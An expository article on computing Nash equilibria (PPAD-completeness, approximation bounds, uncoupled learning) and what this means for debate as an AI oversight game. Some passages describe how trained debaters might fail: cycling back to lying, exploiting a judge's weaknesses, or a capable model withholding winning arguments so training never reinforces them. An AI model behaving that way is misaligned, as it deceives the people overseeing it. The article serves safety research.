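# Equilibria that exist and equilibria that training can find: game theory's limits for AI debate and other oversight games

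## What is the difference between an equilibrium existing and being found?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. Mathematicians have known since 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one Nash equilibrium, but for many games, finding one seems to be infeasible even on the fastest computers.

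Some AI safety research now relies on equilibria. As AI systems take on work that people cannot easily check, researchers have proposed supervising them through games in which one system has an incentive to expose another's faults. In debate, the best-known proposal, two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge picks a winner, and the verdict determines their rewards. Designers try to choose rules that make honest argument the equilibrium. A proof that they have succeeded applies to systems that play the equilibrium, which trained neural networks may or may not do.

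### Matching pennies

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each put down a coin at the same time, heads or tails up. Alice wins Bob's coin if the two match, and Bob wins Alice's if they differ.

| | Bob: heads | Bob: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
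| **Alice: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Alice's payoff comes first in each cell. The two payoffs always add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

Heads and tails are the pure strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. If Alice shows heads with probability $p$ and Bob with probability $q$, Alice's expected payoff is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, and Bob's is the negative of that. A player's best response is the strategy that earns them the most when the other players' strategies are fixed. If Bob shows heads 70% of the time, Alice's best response is to always show heads, which earns her 0.4 coins a round on average.

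No pair of pure strategies is a Nash equilibrium here, because in every cell the loser would have done better by showing the other side. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose by a fair toss. Nothing Alice does against a fair toss earns her more than zero on average, so she has no reason to change, and the same is true for Bob.

Real players are rarely so exact, so game theorists also use a looser notion. In an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Suppose Alice's coin is slightly bent and lands heads 55% of the time, while Bob still tosses a fair one. Bob could gain 0.1 a round by always playing tails, and Alice could gain nothing by any change, so their pair of strategies is a 0.1-equilibrium.

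Exploitability measures how weak a single strategy is, regardless of who the actual opponent is. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives the usual definition for two-player zero-sum games, which is the value of the game to Alice (the most she can guarantee herself) minus what her strategy earns against the opponent who is worst for it. The value of matching pennies is zero, so Alice's exploitability is $|2p-1|$. That is 0.1 for the bent coin and 1 if she always shows heads. Even with an exploitability of 1, she may have a long winning record against people who have not noticed her habit, so a good win rate is weak evidence of equilibrium play.

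The worst opponent for a strategy is obvious in matching pennies, but computing an exact best response is intractable in large games, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains. Researchers therefore train an opponent to attack the strategy and measure how much that opponent wins. This gives only a lower bound on how much the strategy can lose, since a better attacker might win more.

### What von Neumann and Nash proved

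The notion of a game's value rests on a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. Write $A$ for the table of Alice's payoffs, and $x$ and $y$ for the mixed strategies of Alice and Bob. For every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies,

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{\top} A y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^{\top} A y .$$

On the left side of the minimax equation, Alice announces her mixed strategy first and Bob plays his best response. On the right side, Bob goes first. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, presents the minimax theorem as an answer to whether moving first is a handicap. In matching pennies, a player who has to reveal a pure strategy first always loses. With mixed strategies, the order makes no difference if both players play optimally, and the expected payoff, which is the same on both sides of the equation,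 is called the value of the game.

This minimax theorem implies that a strategy guarantees the value exactly when it is an equilibrium strategy, and that each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. Linear programming, a standard optimization technique, finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the payoff table.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that any game with finitely many players and pure strategies, zero-sum or not, has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize among their strategies. But the convenient properties of zero-sum games do not carry over to all these games, as an example in Roughgarden's lectures shows. Alice and Bob want to have dinner together, but Alice prefers the Italian restaurant and Bob the Thai one. A shared dinner is worth 2 to whoever prefers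 the restaurant and 1 to the other, and eating alone is worth 0. Both going to the Italian restaurant is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the Thai one. In a third equilibrium, each goes to their own favorite with probability 2/3. They then eat alone with probability 5/9, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 they would get from sharing dinner at the restaurant they like less. Knowing that an equilibrium exists therefore does little to predict which one the players will reach or whether it will be good for them.

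Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that an equilibrium exists by defining a rule that takes any combination of mixed strategies and shifts each player's probabilities toward the pure strategies that would have given that player a higher payoff. The equilibria are exactly the combinations that the rule leaves unchanged. The rule is continuous, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map of a closed, bounded and convex region into itself leaves some point unchanged, so there is at least one equilibrium. But *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) points out that Brouwer's proof establishes that such a point exists without showing how to compute it.

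Nash's rule identifies an equilibrium once the players are at one, but applying it repeatedly does not always lead them there. In matching pennies, suppose Alice starts by showing heads 70% of the time and Bob 50%. Applying the rule once moves them to 70% and 36%, a second time to 50% and 28%, and a third time to 35% and 28%. They are now farther from the equilibrium, where both show heads half the time, than when they started, and they are circling it.

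In his 1951 paper, Nash solved a toy poker game for three players, with one-card hands and only high and low cards, by eliminating options until four unknown probabilities remained. He wrote that for much more complex games, perhaps only approximate methods would be feasible. That prediction has held up rather well. Ganzfried's test case is three-player Kuhn poker, also a toy game, in which each player receives one card and there is one round of betting. An exact solver took 1.1 seconds to solve the version with a four-card deck, but had not solved the five-card version after eight hours. Ganzfried knows of no exact algorithm that can solve the five-card version, although his own approximate method reaches an exploitability of 0.0016.

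A better algorithm might be enough to solve small benchmarks like these. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) notes that Nash's proof left open whether a fast algorithm exists for games in general. The paper gives strong reason to think that none does, because finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD.

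### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game that most later work on debate builds on. It runs as follows:

1. Two AI agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
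5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, and each agent's training pushes it to win as often as possible.

The judge is a human or, because human time is expensive, a model trained to imitate one. After training, nobody needs to run the debates, so the agent can answer directly. The user then relies on whatever behavior the agent learned from the game.

*AI safety via debate* uses the running example of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents follow a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice. An agent who changes the subject, as Alice would by proposing Hawaii, should lose, because that agent is conceding that the objection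 was good. If both agents are strong, the line they pursue is evidence about all the lines they could have pursued, much as one game between two Go masters is evidence about who had the better position.

Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, an agent that expects a capable opponent does best to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues analyzed an idealized version in which the judge is a fast algorithm and the debaters have unlimited computing power. They showed that optimally played debates can correctly settle far more questions than the judge could alone. Since no real system has unlimited computing power, they proposed approximating optimal play through self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself. This method had recently produced superhuman programs for Go and chess.

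### Four separate questions

"Honesty is the equilibrium of the debate game" is a claim about the game, though it can sound like a prediction about trained systems. To get from the claim to the prediction, we have to answer four questions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

- **Existence:** does the game have an equilibrium?
- **Computation:** can any algorithm at all compute one quickly?
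- **Learning:** does the particular learning rule in use reach one?
- **Honesty:** is the equilibrium that it reaches an honest one?

For debate, existence looks like the easy part. A limit on the number and length of statements makes the set of pure strategies finite, and the classical theorems then apply, at least to players who are free to use any mixture of them. (A neural network of fixed size is not quite such a player.)

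Computing an equilibrium of debate is harder than showing that one exists. Debate is zero-sum, and linear programming solves zero-sum games quickly relative to the size of the payoff table. But debate's table is enormous, because a pure strategy is a complete plan for what to say after every possible exchange. If each statement had to be one of only 1,000 sentences, Bob would have 1,000 to the power of 1,000 ways to plan his reply to Alice's opening alone. A tree of moves describes the game more compactly, but the tree of all possible texts is also too large to write out.

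Even a fast algorithm for computing an equilibrium would not show that players can learn to reach it. Roughgarden cautions that solving a linear program does not resemble how players make decisions, and that a more convincing result would describe a plausible process by which they reach equilibrium through repeated play. Some such processes exist for zero-sum games, but in general games many natural learning rules are guaranteed to reach only weaker solutions, known as correlated equilibria. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains why self-play should converge stably to optimal play, and they described how it might fail. Both agents learn to be honest, forget how to refute lies because there are none to refute, and then one agent goes back to lying and wins for a while. The same kind of cycling occurs in matching pennies. *AI safety via debate* (2018), the OpenAI blog post that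 announced the work, also warned that nothing guarantees optimal play or correct statements.

Even if training found an equilibrium, the agents might not be honest. If the judge ignores the debate and tosses a coin, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium with zero exploitability, so any learning rule reaches one immediately, whatever the agents say. More realistically, if a judge reliably falls for a certain kind of argument, that argument becomes part of optimal play. Training will at best come near an equilibrium, so what matters is how agents behave near one. Irving and colleagues hoped that such agents would miss some arguments without trying to mislead, but conceded that this hope was far from a solid argument.

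"AI safety via debate" reports one experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest agent won 88.9% of the games. But neither agent had learned to debate, since both chose their moves by brute-force search with full access to the judge. The result is encouraging evidence that strong play favors honesty in a very simple game, but it leaves open whether training would produce such play.

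Later theory has also mostly worked on honesty, along with how much computation an honest debater needs. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) designed rules under which honesty is a dominant strategy for a certain class of problems, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does. They set out to improve on the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), whose guarantee depends on training methods that converge to a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player commits first and the other best-responds. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be much easier to train for. That seems plausible, since an agent can learn that honesty is its best choice without tracking an opponent whose strategy keeps changing, but it is a claim about learning that their theorems do not establish.

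*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows the separation most clearly. It sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a debate-trained system. The first claim is that training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the game, and the second is that the system makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases in such equilibria. The first claim is hard to establish for a reason that doesn't arise in the coin example. A capable model might avoid trying out certain winning arguments, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out robustly. One check they suggest is, in effect, an exploitability test, in which the developer freezes Alice, keeps training Bob against her, and sees whether her reward falls.

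## Why is a Nash equilibrium hard to compute if one always exists?

When the payoff table is short enough to write out, it is easy to check a proposed equilibrium by comparing each player's current payoff with what each of that player's pure strategies would pay. Finding an equilibrium means searching for something that is known to exist, but with no indication of where it is. Complexity theorists study such searches through a puzzle called End-of-Line.

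### The End-of-Line puzzle

Take the eight strings of three bits as the nodes of a graph. Two programs describe the arrows between them. Program $S$ outputs a node's successor, and program $P$ outputs its predecessor. An arrow runs from $u$ to $v$ if the programs agree about it, so that $S(u)=v$ and $P(v)=u$. Suppose they produce these arrows:

- 000 → 101 → 011 → 110
- 010 → 111
- 001 → 100 → 001, which is a loop

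Every node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph can contain only lines, loops and isolated nodes. The node 000 has an arrow out and none in, so it is the end of a line. A line has two ends, so at least one more end must exist. The task is to find any end other than 000, and here 110, 010 and 111 all count.

With eight nodes, it takes only three steps to follow the arrows from 000 to 110. But a few pages of code can handle strings of 300 bits, which gives a graph with $2^{300}$ nodes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The line that starts at 000…0 may pass through most of them. Nobody has found an algorithm that can use the code of $S$ and $P$ to work out quickly where the line goes for all programs.

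*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) defines the problem formally. The input is two circuits, $S$ and $P$, each with $m$ input bits and $m$ output bits, such that $P(0^m)=0^m\neq S(0^m)$. The solver must find an $x$ where a line stops, so that $P(S(x))\neq x$, or where another line starts, so that $S(P(x))\neq x\neq 0^m$.

Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD in 1994. It contains every search problem that a polynomial-time algorithm can translate into End-of-Line, so that any solution to End-of-Line translates back into a solution of the original problem. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if End-of-Line also translates into it. A fast algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

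Nobody has proved that PPAD is hard, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. But there is evidence that it is hard. An algorithm that can only run $S$ and $P$, without reading their code, provably needs exponentially many runs in the worst case. Cryptographers have also shown that a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD would solve learning with errors, a problem that underlies much modern encryption, far faster than experts think possible.

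### From a game to a line

Nash's 1951 proof used a rule that shifts each player's probabilities toward better strategies. The equilibria are the probabilities that the rule leaves unchanged. In matching pennies, two probabilities describe both players' strategies, so the rule acts on points in a square.

One way to search for a fixed point is to cut the square into tiny triangles and color each corner red, yellow or blue according to the direction in which the rule moves it. Any side with one red and one yellow corner counts as a door. A triangle with corners of all three colors has exactly one door, and every other triangle has two or none. With a suitable coloring around the edge of the square, there is one door in from outside. Someone who enters there and leaves each triangle by its other door can never return to a triangle they have visited, so the walk must stop, and it can stop only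 in a triangle with all three colors. The rule moves that triangle's corners in conflicting directions. Since the rule is continuous and the triangle is tiny, the rule can move each corner only slightly, so the players are at an approximate equilibrium there.

This walk is an instance of End-of-Line, with triangles as nodes, doors as arrows and the entrance as the known end. The walk also works in higher dimensions, so finding an approximate equilibrium with any number of players belongs to PPAD. For two players, the Lemke–Howson algorithm of 1964 follows a similar path to an exact equilibrium. Both methods always reach an equilibrium, but the path can be exponentially long.

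### From a line to a game

PPAD also contains easy problems, so membership alone doesn't show that equilibria are hard to compute. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD by translating in the opposite direction, from End-of-Line into a game.

The construction first draws the lines of the graph as thin tubes inside a three-dimensional cube. A continuous function $f$ moves points along the tubes, and moves all points far from the tubes in one default direction. The only points that $f$ hardly moves are near the ends of lines. A circuit of simple arithmetic gates then computes $f$, and the last step is to build a game that imitates the circuit. Each player has two strategies, 0 and 1, and the probability of playing 1 represents a number.

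To see how players can do arithmetic, suppose that players X and Y play 1 with probabilities $x$ and $y$, whose sum is at most 1. The goal is to make player Z play 1 with probability $z=x+y$. A helper, W, chooses between a payoff of $x+y$ and a payoff of $z$. Z earns 1 by playing 1 when W takes $x+y$ or by playing 0 when W takes $z$. If $z$ were smaller than $x+y$, W would always take $x+y$ and Z would always play 1, so $z$ would be 1, which is not smaller than $x+y$. If $z$ were larger, W would always take $z$ and Z would always play 0, so $z$ would be 0, which is not larger than $x+y$. Therefore, $z=x+y$ in every equilibrium.

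Similar groups of players multiply by constants and compare numbers. Comparison is unreliable when the two numbers are nearly equal, so Daskalakis and colleagues evaluated $f$ at many neighboring points and averaged the results. If the circuit's outputs are fed back in as its inputs, every equilibrium encodes a point that $f$ leaves in place, and that point reveals the end of a line.

That game has many players, but a few stand-ins can represent them all. Each stand-in picks one of the original players and a strategy for that player. A high-stakes side game, much like matching pennies, makes the stand-ins represent everyone equally often. Daskalakis and colleagues used this method to reduce the game to three players. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved PPAD-completeness for two players, which surprised many researchers because the two-player case had seemed closer to linear programming.

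This result does not apply to two-player zero-sum games, because linear programming solves them. Rubinstein's version of the construction shows fairly clearly why the hard games are not zero-sum. Alice's mixed strategy encodes a point $x^{A}$ and Bob's encodes a point $x^{B}$. Alice does best by making $\lVert x^{A}-x^{B}\rVert$ small, and Bob does best by making $\lVert f(x^{A})-x^{B}\rVert$ small. Both distances are zero when $x^{A}=x^{B}=f(x^{A})$, so the players' interests partly coincide.

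### Why the problem is not NP-hard, and when it becomes so

The usual way to show that a problem is hard, proving it NP-hard, almost certainly cannot work for finding a Nash equilibrium. Such a proof shows that a fast algorithm for the problem would also give a fast algorithm for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true.

Suppose that someone could translate every formula into a two-player game, so that any equilibrium revealed either a satisfying assignment or the fact that none exists. The game for an unsatisfiable formula would still have an equilibrium, because every game does, and anyone could check that equilibrium quickly to confirm that the formula is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, which most complexity theorists believe is false. Roughgarden therefore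 describes computing an equilibrium as easier than solving an NP-complete problem, under suitable assumptions.

A Nash equilibrium always exists, but one with a particular further property may not, and deciding whether it does can be NP-hard. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium in which both players earn at least a given amount. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later obtained many similar results from a single construction. They turned a Boolean formula into a game that always has an equilibrium in which both players use a default strategy and earn almost nothing. The game has other equilibria exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and both players earn much more in those. Even deciding whether a game has a second equilibrium is therefore NP-hard.

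If a game has both honest and dishonest equilibria, a designer who wants the honest one faces a similar selection problem. The proofs do not apply directly to debate, because they concern games that are not zero-sum.

### How close can a fast algorithm get?

An approximate equilibrium might be good enough in practice. The results below assume payoffs between 0 and 1. If a player's payoff is the probability of winning, an ε of 0.3 means the player might be able to raise that probability by as much as 30 percentage points by changing strategy.

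The two-player problem is still PPAD-complete when ε has to shrink as an inverse power of the game's size. For a fixed ε, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a better method in 2003. In a game where each player has $N$ pure strategies, they sample roughly $(\log N)/\varepsilon^2$ strategies at random from each player's mixture in an exact equilibrium. If each player then chooses uniformly from the resulting list, every option's payoff stays within about ε of what it was, because a modest sample gives a good estimate, as in an opinion poll. Some pair of short lists must therefore be an approximate equilibrium, and an algorithm can find it by trying all the pairs, without knowing the exact equilibrium.

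This takes $N^{O((\log N)/\varepsilon^2)}$ steps, which is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only with the logarithm of $N$. With 1,000 strategies and an ε of 0.1, that is still more than $10^{2000}$ steps even if the hidden constant is 1, which is far too many to run.

Rubinstein showed that, for sufficiently small fixed ε, no algorithm can do much better than the method of Lipton and colleagues if PPAD-ETH holds. PPAD-ETH is the assumption that solving End-of-Line takes $2^{\tilde{\Omega}(n)}$ steps, where $n$ is the combined size of the two circuits. Rubinstein translated an End-of-Line puzzle of size $n$ into a two-player game in which each player has roughly $N=2^{\sqrt{n}}$ strategies. Since $N^{\log N}$ is then about $2^n$, an algorithm that solved the game in far fewer than $N^{\log N}$ steps would solve the puzzle faster than PPAD-ETH permits. *The Fine-Grained Complexity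 of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) extends the bound to an ε that shrinks as the game grows, and finds that the method of Lipton and colleagues remains close to optimal there too.

Polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee only a larger ε. One from 2006 guarantees an ε of 0.5 and is simple enough to run by hand. Alice picks any strategy, Bob picks a best response to it, and Alice picks a best response to Bob's choice. She then plays each of her two strategies half the time. Alice can improve only on the half in which she plays her original strategy, and Bob only on the half in which she plays her new one, so neither can gain more than 0.5.

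Better algorithms lowered the guarantee to 0.3393, where it stayed for fifteen years, and then to 1/3. Davit Gondauri then reported a guarantee $7.5\times10^{-45}$ below 1/3. Shortly afterward, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered it to about 0.3095, with an algorithm and proof that OpenAI's coding tool Codex developed. The gap between 0.3095 and Rubinstein's small, unspecified constant remains open.

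The guarantees get worse as players are added. Known algorithms for $k$ players achieve an ε of roughly $1-1/k$, and an ε of 1 is worthless because every combination of strategies meets it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that this decline is unavoidable under PPAD-ETH, because for every ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an ε-equilibrium.

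Their proof, which OpenAI models helped to find, turns a hard two-player game into a game with many players. Each player submits a sequence of strategy pairs for the original game. Over several rounds, a filter marks down sequences whose pairs score badly against the mix of submissions. A player earns 1 if the filter never marks down their sequence and 0 otherwise, and the filter is strict enough to keep the average payoff near 0. If the submissions don't reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game, some sequence would almost certainly avoid being marked down, and every player could gain nearly 1 by switching to it. The submissions at any ε-equilibrium must therefore reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game. The number of players has to be large when ε is close to 1. When ε is 0.99, for instance, the known algorithms handle games with up to 100 players.

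### What AI-found proofs changed in autumn 2026

Two results from AI companies affected the foundations of this theory within about a month. One strengthened the case that equilibria are hard to find, and the other removed a famous assumption that resembles PPAD-ETH.

In September 2026, OpenAI proved the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein had proposed a decade earlier. It concerns circuits with feedback, like the one the game above imitates. Researchers already knew that finding values that approximately satisfy every gate is PPAD-hard. The conjecture was that the problem stays hard even when a small constant fraction of the gates may fail altogether (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*). The name comes from probabilistically checkable proofs, which are used similarly to show that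 NP-complete problems are hard to approximate.

The theorem means that in games with many players, it can be hard even to make most players nearly satisfied. This holds when each player has two strategies and interacts with only three others. But Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, showed that the generalized-circuit problem becomes easy once more than a fifth of the gates may fail. If every gate has to work, the problem is PPAD-complete for errors below 1/6 and easy from 1/6 upward.

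Several results that depended on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture no longer do. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026) had used it to show that approximate equilibria are hard to compute in a standard model of markets, and *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) had used it to show hardness for a weaker kind of equilibrium. Golowich's lower bound, which had also assumed PPAD-ETH, now needs only that assumption.

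In October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had conjectured in 1999 that 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c>0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. The new algorithms take only

$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since given an elementary proof in 18 pages, as Cook (2026) noted in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

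The exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of $n$ once $n$ is large enough, but the saving grows extremely slowly. At a million variables, it divides the exponent by about 1.4 if the hidden constant is 1. Dias and Lima (2026) calculated in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* that if the constant is 3, the general bound beats trying every assignment only beyond about $10^{126}$ variables. The method also doesn't extend to every problem in NP. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that it gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem.

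The new 3-SAT algorithms also speed up End-of-Line, because a formula can express the condition that $x$ is the end of a line using a number of variables proportional to the size of $S$ and $P$. But PPAD-ETH, unlike ETH, allows for a speedup of this size. The tilde in $2^{\tilde{\Omega}(n)}$ means that the exponent only has to be at least $n$ divided by some power of $\log n$. The new algorithms divide $n$ by less than $\sqrt{\log n}$, so they do not contradict PPAD-ETH, as Deng and colleagues observe. Rubinstein's bound also allows for such factors, so it is unchanged.

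Many consequences of ETH survive for a similar reason. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recovers most of them, with slightly smaller exponents, from a weaker hypothesis that dates from 1990.

PPAD-ETH is less secure than it looked in 2016, when Rubinstein gave two reasons to think a refutation unlikely. End-of-Line is provably hard for algorithms that cannot read the circuits, and researchers widely relied on ETH. ETH has since failed, so the comparison with it now counts against PPAD-ETH. Its failure also somewhat weakens the first argument, because satisfiability too requires exponentially many tries if an algorithm can only test assignments. The PPAD-completeness results do not depend on either hypothesis.

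### Typical games and structured games

PPAD-completeness is a worst-case result: no algorithm is fast on every game unless all of PPAD is easy. The proofs use games whose payoffs encode a circuit, which in turn encodes a maze, and ordinary games may be much easier. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta showed in 2005 that if the payoffs in a two-player game are independent random numbers, a simple search finds an equilibrium in polynomial time with high probability, because there is usually one in which each player mixes among only a few strategies. Random payoffs are a poor model of most real games, though. Chen, Deng and Teng also found that adding a little random noise to the payoffs of a hard game does not, in general, make it easy.

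The difficulty of computing an equilibrium can depend more on a game's structure than on its size. In Colonel Blotto, a classic model of competition for resources, each player divides a budget of soldiers among several battlefields. With 100 soldiers and ten battlefields, a player has about four trillion pure strategies, yet fast algorithms solve the standard zero-sum version. Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, proved that the general version is PPAD-hard even with two battlefields, where a player with 100 soldiers has only 101 pure strategies. They also found an algorithm that is fast regardless of the number of strategies, for games in which the sum of the two players' payoffs has a sufficiently simple form.

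Small changes to the rules can also decide whether a game is tractable. Pollatos and Kontogiannis studied a multiplayer version of Colonel Blotto in which whoever sends the most soldiers to a battlefield wins it. An algorithm can find an exact equilibrium in which no player randomizes in polynomial time if tied players each receive the battlefield's full value, but if they split the value equally, computing even a close approximation of an equilibrium is PPAD-hard with five players.

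## Can players learn their way to a Nash equilibrium?

PPAD-hardness limits how fast players can reach an equilibrium, but they might still get there eventually. Economists often defend the Nash equilibrium by arguing that people who play a game repeatedly, adjusting as they go, should end up at an equilibrium even if nobody can calculate it. For this to hold in general, some learning rule would have to lead players to an equilibrium in every game. Researchers have proposed dozens of rules since the mid-twentieth century, but each one either fails in some games or requires something implausible, such as a blind search through all the possibilities.

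### Uncoupled dynamics

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, traced much of the difficulty to what the players know. They call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs. Write $x$ for everyone's current mixed strategies and $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff function. An uncoupled rule then has the form

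$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = F_i(x;\, u_i).$$

Most familiar learning rules are uncoupled. For example, a player who shifts toward a best response needs to know the other players' current strategies but not their payoffs. The definition restricts only the information a player can use, so $F_i$ can be any smooth function of that information, including one that lowers the player's payoff. Without this restriction, players in a game with a single equilibrium could work it out from everyone's payoffs and move straight toward it.

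Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule of this form guarantees convergence, even if every game considered has exactly one equilibrium. One of their two proofs uses a three-player version of matching pennies that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Alice wants her coin to differ from Bob's, Bob wants his to differ from Carol's, and Carol wants hers to differ from Alice's. Each earns 1 for succeeding and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, all three toss fair coins.

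Now suppose that Carol's payoff is $c$ instead of 1 when she shows heads and Alice shows tails. Carol is willing to randomize only if heads and tails give her the same expected payoff, which requires Alice to show heads with probability $c/(1+c)$. If $c$ is 1.1, Alice must show heads about 52% of the time, while Bob and Carol still show heads half the time. Alice's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on Carol's payoffs, which Alice cannot use under an uncoupled rule.

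Suppose an uncoupled rule always converged. When $c$ is 1.1, the equilibrium is for Alice to play heads 52% of the time and the others 50%, so the rule must keep her at 52% when they are all playing this way. Her own payoffs are the same when $c$ is 1, so the rule must also keep her at 52% in the original game, where she should move back to 50%. The same argument works for every probability close to a half. Alice therefore never corrects a small error of her own while Bob and Carol toss fair coins, and by symmetry neither Bob nor Carol does when the other two players toss fair coins.

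Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the three players' speeds at the equilibrium. Its diagonal entries measure how each player reacts to their own displacement, and they are all zero. The eigenvalues of a matrix have the same sum as its diagonal entries, so the eigenvalues of $J$ sum to zero. But Hart and Mas-Colell require small disturbances to die out at an exponential rate, so every eigenvalue must have a negative real part and the sum must be negative. This is a contradiction, so no such rule exists. The proof needs only values of $c$ very close to 1, so every rule of this kind fails on some slight variation of a single game.

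### Random search and what it costs

The 2003 theorem covers deterministic rules that depend only on the current strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, showed that players can escape it if they act at random and remember a little. For games that have a pure equilibrium, it is enough for every player to follow two instructions:

- If everyone has just repeated their previous action, and yours is a best response to the others', play it again.
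- Otherwise, choose an action uniformly at random.

The players vary their actions until they happen to play an equilibrium twice in a row, then repeat it forever. No player can recognize an equilibrium alone, but each can check whether their own action is a best response and go back to varying it if not. Remembering only one round is not enough in general, because a player who is already best-responding must then repeat their action in case the others are best-responding too. In some games, this leaves no way to reach the equilibrium.

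The players reach mixed equilibria only approximately, by searching for a repeated block of rounds in which the frequency of each action stands for its probability. Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young had earlier proposed a rule based on hypothesis testing, in which each player acts on a guess about the others' strategies and makes a new random guess when the evidence contradicts it. Players who follow this rule are close to an equilibrium most of the time, but they leave it infinitely often.

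All these rules are slow. Suppose 20 players have two actions each and the game has one pure equilibrium. If they choose at random, they play it about once in a million rounds. The chance that they repeat it in the next round is again one in a million, so the search takes on the order of a trillion rounds.

Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the search also has to be blind, because convergence fails if players merely refuse to choose whichever action is currently worst for them. In Jordan's game, Alice wants her coin to differ from Bob's, Bob wants his to differ from Carol's, and Carol wants hers to differ from Alice's. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol show heads, tails and heads. Only Carol wants to change, so she switches to tails. Her coin now matches Bob's, so he switches, which gives Alice a reason to switch, and then Carol again. After six switches, they are back where they started.

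Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, showed that a better learning rule could not avoid the long wait. If $n$ players have two actions each and initially know only their own payoffs, reaching an exact equilibrium can require them to exchange a number of bits exponential in $n$, through their moves or otherwise.

Hart and Mansour's proof for mixed equilibria modifies Jordan's game so that Alice must show heads with probability $1/(2-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average of $2^{n-2}$ numbers in Bob's payoffs. Each number is either zero or the reciprocal of a prime, with a different prime for each, so no two combinations have the same average. To play her part of the equilibrium, Alice has to find out which combination Bob has, and that takes $2^{n-2}$ bits, or about 275 billion with 40 players. The exponential size of the payoff tables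 does not explain this result, because they also found that players can reach a correlated equilibrium with only polynomially many bits.

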